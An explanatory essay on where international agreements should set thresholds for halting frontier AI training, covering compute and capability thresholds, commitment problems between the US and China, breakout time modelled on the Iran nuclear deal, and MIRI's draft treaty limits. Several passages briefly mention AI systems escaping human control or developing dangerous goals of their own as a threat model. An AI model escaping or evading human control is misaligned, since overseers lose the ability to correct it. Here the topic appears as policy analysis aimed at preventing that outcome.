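# Setting AI halt thresholds before capabilities promise a strategic advantage

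## What a halt threshold is and why its placement matters

A halt threshold is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) capability at which states that have signed an agreement stop training more capable systems. The halt binds every party and lasts until the parties have met conditions set in the agreement. No such agreement exists, but since 2023 researchers, campaign groups and AI companies have proposed designs for one, or for smaller arrangements that resemble it. The proposals differ considerably on where to set the threshold. Its placement matters because states may accept a halt while AI is mainly a promising commercial technology but refuse one once AI looks likely to decide wars, and the systems that most worry safety researchers may appear at that later stage.

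The systems in question are general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on vast amounts of data, gradually adjusting the billions of numbers that determine each model's behaviour. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. People in the field call the most capable models at any time "the frontier".

### Who stops, and what they stop

Any halt would have to bind the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, they estimate that somebody else would catch up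 in perhaps a couple of years. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a global pause because it believes no country or company will risk its position by stopping alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO states and China sign, some weaker developers stay outside, and American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

The parties to a halt would give up only some AI activities. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), states prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing, monitor chips to verify compliance, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. The plan restricts research because a cap on computing does not stop progress by itself. As Finke points out, better data and algorithms would continue to improve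 models that stay under the cap. He uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition under which the limit may rise, which provides a way out of such an agreement.

Under an immediate ban, training stops when the treaty is signed. PauseAI wants this, and the draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to it, since its ceiling on training runs is below the level of models already in use in 2025. Under a halt threshold, training continues after signature until a measurement shows that a system or a planned training run has reached the agreed level. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this design is attractive because nobody knows whether dangerous systems are two years away or ten, and a conditional treaty's restrictions apply only when serious threats get close. The parties still have to agree on how close those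 threats must be before training stops.

### Three things a threshold can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure: the computation used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, or the estimated risk of harm.

Computation is a convenient basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for a hundred days would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵. Cloud companies can check such a figure without seeing the model. Regulators have therefore favoured this measure. The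 European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting duties at 10²⁶. Neither threshold requires developers to stop, but each triggers duties such as notifying the authorities and reporting safety test results. Treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals, found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

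The spread partly reflects how crude a proxy compute is for capability. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold catches harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones. Improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as five to twenty times more training compute would. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, or using much more compute when the model answers a question. Compute used to answer questions does not count towards a training threshold.

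A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for it only on an existing model, during or after training. They can't tell from a training plan whether a model will cross the threshold, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Still, capabilities are more closely tied to harm than training compute is. Koessler and colleagues would make capabilities the main trigger for strong measures, including pausing. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their safety policies, while regulators have relied on training compute.

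A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A developer could try to estimate the comparable figure for an AI model before deciding whether to train or release it, but the estimate also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues think risk is the right measure in principle, but that current estimates are too unreliable to depend on. They advise using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, basing the decision mainly on tested capability, and keeping computing power as an early filter.

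That advice suits a company or a regulator, but rival states face an extra difficulty. A capability test can trigger a halt only after somebody has built at least part of the system, so one party already holds something the others lack when the halt begins. A computing threshold can block a training run before it starts, but with much weaker justification.

### From company promises to treaties

In 2023, outside testers examined GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before their release and found none that worried them, but it was unclear what a developer should do if a later test came out badly. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause, and other developers, once notified, would pause work on similar models. The developer would then study the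 capability and add safeguards, and everyone would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. A pause would cover training, deployment, access to similar models already released, and the publication of related research. The paper describes four versions of the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty to pause.

The trigger separates this scheme from the general moratorium that an open letter had called for earlier that year. It is also the hardest part to specify. Alaga and Schuett want it very high, because pausing is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous system fails to set it off (a missed alarm). They don't specify where that balance lies. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that agreement gives little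 indication of what counts as sufficient.

Companies meanwhile adopted a milder version for themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how these commitments work. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper, then tried to specify which capabilities should count as X.

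Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, defines a tripwire capability as one that could pose serious catastrophic risks and so should trigger strong, potentially costly safeguards. Such a capability needs a plausible route to harm, safeguards that are hard to build, and a fair chance of arriving soon. Its potential damage must also be very high, and he looked for a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Its description must be precise enough to guide what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. A model that passed one might still lack the capability, but developers should arguably act as though the model had it, because no better test would remain. His six candidates cover basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, broad cyber operations, the discovery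 of software vulnerabilities, persuasion, and research on AI itself.

Both schemes put the trigger near the point of catastrophe to avoid restricting ordinary development. These triggers are late thresholds, meaning that they sit close to the level thought dangerous.

The review by Scholefield and colleagues extends halt thresholds from companies to states by proposing a "conditional AI safety treaty". AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would audit models above a compute threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, whether from misuse or from loss of human control, states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, would need both the United States and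 China, and would make no exception for an international laboratory.

It is less clear how much would stop. The treaty's provisions refer to pausing the model that failed, but *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory's post announcing the review, describes a proposal "to pause AI" once the institutes find its risks unacceptable. Only the wider pause would be a halt in the full sense, and it would require far more of states. Either kind of treaty is a long way off. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want this year's talks between the two governments to stay a modest exchange of technical practice, and the Center for American Progress expected no treaty from the talks.

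### The same capability as a reason to stop and a reason to go on

A strategic advantage is a lead in AI that would markedly change the military, economic or political balance between states. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are not convinced that anyone could get one. The leading state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. But rivals may still fear that a state will gain such an advantage and act on that fear, in the worst case by starting a preventive war. Rivals also may not distinguish a company from its government. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the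 board game Go, as a sign of American state power. The placement of a halt threshold should therefore depend on the capability level at which states expect an advantage, even if they are wrong to expect it.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing their successors, shows how this can conflict with safety. Karnofsky lists it as the last of his tripwires. He would count it as crossed when AI can do all the tasks of a top company's main research teams for about the same total cost, or when AI makes progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 by any other means. In 2024 he estimated that those teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers.

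This is about as strong a reason to stop as there is, and an equally strong reason to go on. Systems could become far better than people at weapons design or hacking before anyone had safeguards ready, and fast-changing training methods could make a model more likely to develop dangerous goals of its own. But Karnofsky expects that a company or country a few months ahead at that point could soon have vastly more capable models than everyone else, and Finke estimates the present American lead at seven months. If both estimates are right, the United States would be giving up a lead large enough to produce that advantage, and China would be agreeing to stop while behind, trusting that its rival had really stopped too. Karnofsky foresees extreme pressure to race and even a danger of violent conflict. He also calls the most serious of these risks speculative and highly debatable, and he discloses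 a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president.

### Where the threshold could sit

AI capability can be pictured as a line, with the systems that companies run today at the near end. An early threshold lies further along but, by definition, below the level at which states expect AI to give a large strategic advantage. The zone of expected advantage covers a stretch of the line because commercial, cyber and military gains may arrive at different points. The suspected danger point, where a system could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control, also lies somewhere on the line.

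Nobody knows where the zone of advantage or the danger point lies, or which comes first. If danger comes well before advantage, even a late threshold would require states to stop before any great advantage was in view. If advantage comes first, a late threshold would require them to stop when the advantage is within reach or one party already has it. If AI research is automated, the two might arrive together.

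A threshold counts as "early" here if it falls short of the zone of advantage, even if it is above the present frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts 10²⁴ FLOP below the frontier of its day, 10²⁵ at it and 10²⁶ above it, and treats the lowest figure as the most cautious choice but one that might impose needless burdens. A threshold set above the frontier may not stay there for long. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would reach a threshold of ten times today's largest run in about twenty months, and if negotiations took longer, the frontier would already have passed it.

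The proposal is to set the halt threshold early, so that states commit to it, and if necessary stop, before any of them expects to give up a large advantage by doing so. This has four drawbacks. Evidence of danger would be weaker, because the systems that triggered the halt would be further from any level thought catastrophic. There would be more false alarms, meaning halts triggered by systems that were not dangerous. Opponents could fairly ask why states should forgo the benefits of AI so soon. And once developers reached the threshold, companies and governments with something to gain would press to move it.

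## The case for stopping early so that states will agree

The argument for an early threshold is that the more AI improves, the more a government gives up by halting. Early on, that is some growth and prestige, but later it is a chance at lasting superiority. The danger probably grows over the same period, but each government has reason to underweight it, because the winner would keep the benefits while a catastrophe would harm everyone. A threshold near the level that gives a decisive advantage therefore requires the largest sacrifice when governments are least willing to make it. If so, they should agree to stop sooner, while the sacrifice is small.

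*Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The commentary places both governments in that region already. If that is right, it is too late to set an early threshold.

### One more generation of models

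Some invented numbers show how a state's incentives can shift. Suppose an agreement is in force, AI has reached the halt threshold, and a state must decide whether to keep its promise or train one more generation of models. The state values a decisive result at 100 and a catastrophe at -100. If it trains, the agreement is certain to collapse, which would be a loss of 5.

In a simple example, a state gains 100 from a decisive advantage, loses 100 in a catastrophe and loses 5 if it breaks the agreement. With an early threshold, the next generation has a 2% chance of being decisive and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Training it brings an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 6, so the state stops. With a late threshold, the chances are 30% and 5%. The expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 10, so the state continues.

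The state is more willing to continue at the late threshold, even though catastrophe is five times as likely there, because a decisive result is fifteen times as likely. With these values, it keeps training whenever the chance of a decisive result exceeds the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. The difference is one point at the early threshold and 25 points at the late one.

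The agreement matters even at the early threshold. If its collapse did the state no harm, training would bring a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, so the state would train anyway. A state therefore needs something to lose at either threshold, such as trade with the other parties or the restraint of its rivals. A penalty just above 1 is enough to hold it at the early threshold, while the late threshold requires one above 25. Rivals who struggle to agree on tariffs are much more likely to manage the smaller penalty.

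A late threshold could also hold if the danger were great enough. In the example, the state would stop there if it put the chance of catastrophe above 25%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce the rules of an AI agreement, makes the general point that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a state loses by abandoning it. Someone who thinks late models would probably be catastrophic may therefore worry less that states will be tempted to continue. But governments would have to share that estimate, and those with the most to gain from continuing also have the most reason to doubt it.

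### Why a promise to stop late may not hold

Even if states signed an agreement now, while they are willing, a late threshold would be a problem because they would have to keep their promise once AI capabilities might offer a strategic advantage, and they would know this when they signed. A late threshold would allow more years of progress, and states would give up almost nothing by signing. Political scientists have studied the problem of promises that are easy to make but hard to keep for decades, mostly to explain wars.

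Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and there should always be some settlement both would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state can't rely on a settlement, even one both sides prefer to war, if the other will later have an incentive to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. His main example is preventive war. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but it can't bind itself not to use its greater strength later. The declining state foresees this and may attack while its odds are still good, even if neither side misunderstands the other.

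Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be to wreck a bargain. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either can fight for the whole flow, but fighting destroys a fraction d of it. State 1's chance of winning a war is p today and will rise by an amount Δ in the next period, then stay there. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, state 2 prefers to fight at once when

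Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is the extra share state 1 will be able to demand once it is stronger, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose that two states divide benefits worth 1 per period, that war destroys a fifth of those benefits, and that state 1's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70%. If state 2 fights now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 0.8, or 0.56 per period. If it waits, state 1 will be strong enough to demand 0.56 for itself, leaving state 2 with 0.44, so state 2 fights. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 for state 2 and 0.4 for state 1, since state 1 can expect only 0.24 from a war today, but state 1 can't be held to that split once it is strong. If its chance of winning were going to rise only from 30% to 40%, waiting would leave state 2 with 0.68, and it would have no reason to fight. In general, when war destroys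 a fifth of the benefits, state 2 fights if state 1's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points in one step. Speed matters as well as size, because a slow rise gives the rising state time to compensate its rival along the way.

In Fearon's and Powell's models of war, the side that expects to lose power breaks the peace. With a halt agreement, the leader may break it to gain a strategic advantage, and the follower, expecting this, may break it first. A late threshold stops the parties just before the expected jump in power. Each can foresee that jump when it signs, so each has reason to doubt the others and prepare in secret. An early threshold would stop them while one further step brings only a small gain in power.

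States that deal with each other repeatedly can often keep agreements without an enforcer, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. This fails when a single betrayal is final, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Early in the development of AI, a cheat would gain much less from one violation, and the other states could respond by resuming their own training. They would have to notice in time, which depends on the breakout time, meaning how long a violator needs to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the United States and China both gain from restraint but are each tempted to advance secretly. In the model, cooperation holds for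 only about nineteen months.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful because, although states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. That would weaken both the temptation to break a halt and the reason to sign one. An early threshold therefore works best while governments take the technology seriously but don't yet expect it to give them a decisive advantage, and that period may be short.

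### Not knowing who would win

States also have a reason to agree early because they don't yet know who will win the race. An equal limit insures a government against losing, so one that expects to win has little interest in it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this case for agreements to share the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

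In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. The winner of an AI race would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, but they could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If both sides have an even chance of winning, each values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal offers fifty times that. The deal becomes less attractive to the leader as its chance of winning rises. At 90%, the leader values the race at about 4,000 guaranteed units and should still take the deal. Above roughly 92%, it would rather race.

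Forethought concludes that both sides should prefer an early deal to a later one, because on average the benefit of a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. It adds that a party confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break an existing deal.

These numbers leave room for delay, since even a leader with a 90% chance accepts an equal split. That result depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A government that valued resources in simple proportion to their quantity would refuse an equal split once its odds passed 50%. At 60%, the race would be worth 6,000 units on average. The example of one more generation also counts gains and losses in simple proportion, so the temptation to race appears sooner there than in Forethought's example. Nobody knows which is closer to how governments think about a decisive advantage. Leaders who fear losing everything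 more than they want to win everything would behave more like those in Forethought's example.

Under a sharing deal, somebody still builds the system and each side gets half of the proceeds, whereas under a halt nobody builds it and the United States keeps its lead. Finke points out that the incentives to join may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. China might still sign if it expected to fall further behind without an agreement, and the United States might sign if it doubted that its lead would last. Uncertainty about the outcome makes both conditions easier to meet but doesn't guarantee them.

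Cold War arms control offers a partial precedent. Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Each remained vulnerable to the other, which made breaking the agreement less attractive. An early halt would serve a similar purpose by preventing anyone from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Waiting for a clear sign

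A late threshold requires governments to recognise the decisive level of capability as they approach it, but they may recognise it only in hindsight. People may need months to find out what a new model can do, including its military uses. By the time governments agree that a system is decisive, one of them may already be using it. An early threshold leaves room for this kind of error.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how to respond to this uncertainty. In her essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't judge each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. She would shorten that period by moving quickly and fairly openly. On her view, an early halt could make things worse by prolonging that period for years. But she also blames the danger on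 the difficulty of observing rivals, and a halt with inspections would make rivals easier to observe than the published test results and visible computing capacity she relies on would. Her objection is much stronger against a halt that nobody can verify.

Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger. He wants governments to act on their common interests before a crisis, and notes that the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Past arms control agreements with serious verification took years of negotiation and research. He asks for shared safety and security standards, which fall well short of a halt. His point about timing still applies to halt thresholds, because states that start negotiating late won't have an agreement in time to stop early.

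The institute behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has also proposed that states prepare to halt AI development before deciding whether to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. States would build it now and use it if and when there was enough political will, so governments that disagree about the danger could still cooperate. But if the argument for an early threshold is right, the leading state may be least willing to stop when the evidence of danger is strongest. Public alarm could make it more willing, particularly after a serious accident.

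### An agreement before any rival deploys

A related proposal is for rivals to settle their terms before any of them deploys advanced AI. Suppose a government has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It could accept this, negotiate, or threaten the rival. Great powers sometimes accept a rival's new weapons, as the United States did when the Soviet Union acquired nuclear bombs, but they seldom do so calmly. The government could threaten sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, all of which governments have considered or used against nuclear programmes. Such measures tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and they can escalate. Negotiation looks like the least bad option.

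The agreement would have two main clauses. The first would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system until its makers could prove that it reliably pursues the intended goals. "Deployment" includes starting a training run likely to produce advanced AI, so this clause would work as a halt just before the final run. The second would set out in advance what such a system may be used for, which should be easier to agree on for medical research than for anything with military uses.

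That makes it a very late threshold. The rival is two years from success and everyone knows who it is, so the commitment problem is close to its worst. Inspectors could monitor chips, training data and the movements of researchers, but it is unclear whether this would reassure the other side enough. The case for an early threshold uses the same comparison of the three options, but states would make the agreement sooner, when no government can yet name the likely winner.

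### What the argument takes for granted

The argument for an early threshold combines ideas developed for other purposes. Fearon and Powell sought to explain war, Forethought to support sharing deals, and Brundage to support common standards. Applying these ideas together to AI rests on several assumptions.

In the example of one more generation, the state considers only that generation's 2% chance of a decisive result and ignores the later generations it would make possible. A government that looked further ahead might also count the advantage those later generations could bring, and so refuse to stop even at the early threshold. Past treaties may provide some evidence of whether real governments do this.

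The example also sets the prize at 100, as large as the catastrophe. Fearon doubts that AGI would bring a military prize of that size. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. A country that can still destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever AI the invader has. If governments valued the prize at 30 instead of 100, the expected gain at the late threshold would be 9 against an expected loss of 10, and they would stop even then, so the case for stopping early would be much weaker. But Fearon's doubts, like those of Patell and Guest, affect what governments do only if leaders share them.

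The argument also assumes equal limits. It works best when the two states are equally advanced or can't tell which is ahead. A government that knows it is trailing may expect an equal limit to keep it behind permanently, and one that knows it is ahead may demand better terms.

Finally, the other parties must be able to see whether a state complies. The example assumes that continuing to train is certain to end the agreement. A state that thought it might get away with secret training would count only part of that loss. At the early threshold, it would still stop if it put its chance of getting caught above one in five, because at one in five the expected loss (1 from the catastrophe plus a fifth of the 5 from losing the agreement) equals the gain of 2. At the late threshold, it would continue even if it were certain to be caught.

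## The case for stopping early to leave time to catch a violator

An early threshold would also give the other parties more time to catch a violator. If a state secretly resumes training, the others have to notice, decide the evidence is good, and stop the project before it reaches the dangerous level. The time they have to do this, called the breakout time, shrinks as the permitted level rises. This reason for stopping early doesn't depend on how much states want a strategic advantage. Even a government that sincerely preferred a halt would hesitate to rely on one if a rival could profit from breaking it before anybody noticed.

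### The Iran deal's one-year target

Negotiators have built an agreement around breakout time before. Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, and a weapon needs about 90%. Iran raised the share with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed. Breakout time was how long Iran would need to produce enough uranium at the 90% level for one bomb. JINSA (2022), an American security think tank, puts that amount at 20 kilograms or more.

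Breakout time depends on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile and on the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and allowed it to enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest and least efficient type. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), these limits lengthened breakout time from two or three months to twelve.

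Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that Washington told its negotiators to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The negotiators chose limits to meet that target and could trade one against another, for instance by allowing a larger stockpile with fewer centrifuges, as long as the breakout time stayed the same. The target reflected how long governments need to react. JINSA warns that with less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond to it.

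The one-year breakout time was never meant to last indefinitely. The centrifuge limit was set to run for ten years and the limits on enrichment and stockpile for fifteen (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*). After seeing Iran's plans for the later years, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. But the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran put more centrifuges to work, and by December 2020 breakout time was already back to three or four months. The deal is good evidence that negotiators can design limits around a time target, but it also shows that a well-chosen target isn't enough to keep an agreement in force.

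### Two to three years for AI

A proposal from September 2026 would copy this design for AI. States would choose a breakout time and then set whatever limits produce it. The dangerous level would be AI that can do AI research entirely on its own, or that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. The main limits would be on how capable a model anyone may keep and how many AI chips anyone may hold. A pause that permitted GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that permitted only an older, weaker model but let everyone hold twice as many chips.

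The proposed target is a breakout time of at least two to three years. Slow institutions need roughly one year to react, so one year would be enough if breakout time could be measured accurately. But forecasts of AI progress are poor, and an estimate of three years that turns out to be one is much safer than an estimate of one year that turns out to be four months. The proposal also assumes that fully automated AI research is only one or two years away at the present pace. If so, a halt at today's frontier would already miss the target, and states would have to destroy the newest models. Someone who expects automated research to take another ten years could use the same target to justify a threshold well above the frontier.

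The proposal depends on the claim that each advance in AI speeds up the next. Capable models help researchers build their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Raising the threshold slightly can therefore greatly shorten the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from the threshold to a dangerous system. A model that is harmless in itself may still be too capable to permit, because a violator could go on to build a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

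The last stretch to weapons-grade uranium is also short, because a plant that has enriched uranium to 4% has already done about three-quarters of the work. Uranium is therefore less different from AI than it seems, even though enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more.

Gan models this acceleration for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, development takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the progress and only three for the second. If development halted at the midpoint, a violator with the leader's resources would be three months from the end of the period. Gan presents this as a scenario, not an estimate. How strongly AI progress compounds is uncertain, and if research also gets harder as it advances, the remaining time would shrink more evenly as the threshold rose.

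### How long the gap has to be

Suppose a state is considering a secret project to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. Success would be worth 100 to it, getting caught would cost it 20, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the project each month. If p is the state's chance of finishing unseen, cheating pays when

100p > 20(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed one in six. The chance of staying hidden is 80% after one month, 33% after five and 16.8% after eight. It drops below one in six shortly afterwards, so the gap between the permitted and the dangerous level must be just over eight months.

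The required gap depends heavily on the inspectors. If their monthly chance of success were 10%, the gap would have to be 17 months, and at 5% it would have to be almost three years. The gap grows proportionally less than the prize. Raising the prize tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, lengthens the gap from eight months to about eighteen.

Eight months is also a bare minimum. It only makes cheating not worth the risk, and a state that miscalculated or cheated anyway would still succeed one time in six. Holding its chance of success to 5% would take more than 13 months, and to 1% nearly 21. Other states also need time to act once they have found the project, and each month they spend deciding adds a month to the gap needed. The example also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of finding the site each month, but a site they missed in January because it was well hidden will probably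 still be well hidden in June. These problems make the proposed target of two to three years look less excessive.

Breakout time can also shrink even when everyone complies. In Gan's model, the United States and China stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A trailing country that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Monitoring has to become more intensive to compensate, and cooperation in the model ends when the burden of monitoring eventually exceeds the agreement's benefit to either side. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation ends after 11 months instead of 19.

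Time is even shorter when rivals are closer. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. These results come from chosen inputs, but the mechanism is plausible. The Iran deal limited centrifuges for the same reason. A halt that also limited the number of chips would make the available time shrink more slowly.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

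The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the plan in advance, get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also caps post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, at 10²³ FLOP.

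A separate rule would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic rate would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody who stayed below the chip limit would therefore need two years to break the training limit, close to the breakout time in the September proposal. But this is only the time to an illegal run, and the time from there to a dangerous system is unknown.

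The ban would start at training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost around a million dollars each, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two well-known models that anyone can download, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans, four of which set a hard cap on training. MIRI's cap is the lowest, another is ten times higher, and the other two are a thousand times higher.

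MIRI would set the limit far below today's frontier models, even though it doesn't think they are dangerous in the sense that concerns it. Its main reason is that nobody knows what larger models will be able to do. Developers can use small training runs to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but nobody can reliably tell from that score whether it will have an ability such as automating research. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

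Scher and colleagues also think the cliff may be close. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggests that AI is speeding up the companies' own research. The agreement would probably take one or two years to come into force, and models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would improve in that time. If a dangerous model were trained first, states would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

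These reasons support caution but don't establish any particular number. MIRI admits that 10²⁴ is a gamble on how much compute superintelligence needs, and critics object that limits like this are far too low.

### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

Because algorithms and data keep improving, a limit that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. MIRI now thinks the trend is much faster, and in December 2025 it suggested that the compute needed to match existing models might fall 60-fold a year. The table shows how each rate, and a tenfold rate for comparison, would affect a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

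| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that 10²⁴ FLOP would replace after one year | After two years | Time until the limit must fall to 10²² to permit the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, negotiators could sign a treaty and revise its limit every couple of years. If it improves sixtyfold, a limit of 10²⁴ agreed today would allow models equivalent to a 10²⁵ run within about seven months. The higher figure may overstate the problem, because matching an existing model is easier than reaching a new level of capability. Still, the difference between the two rates matters more to the treaty than whether its initial limit is 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

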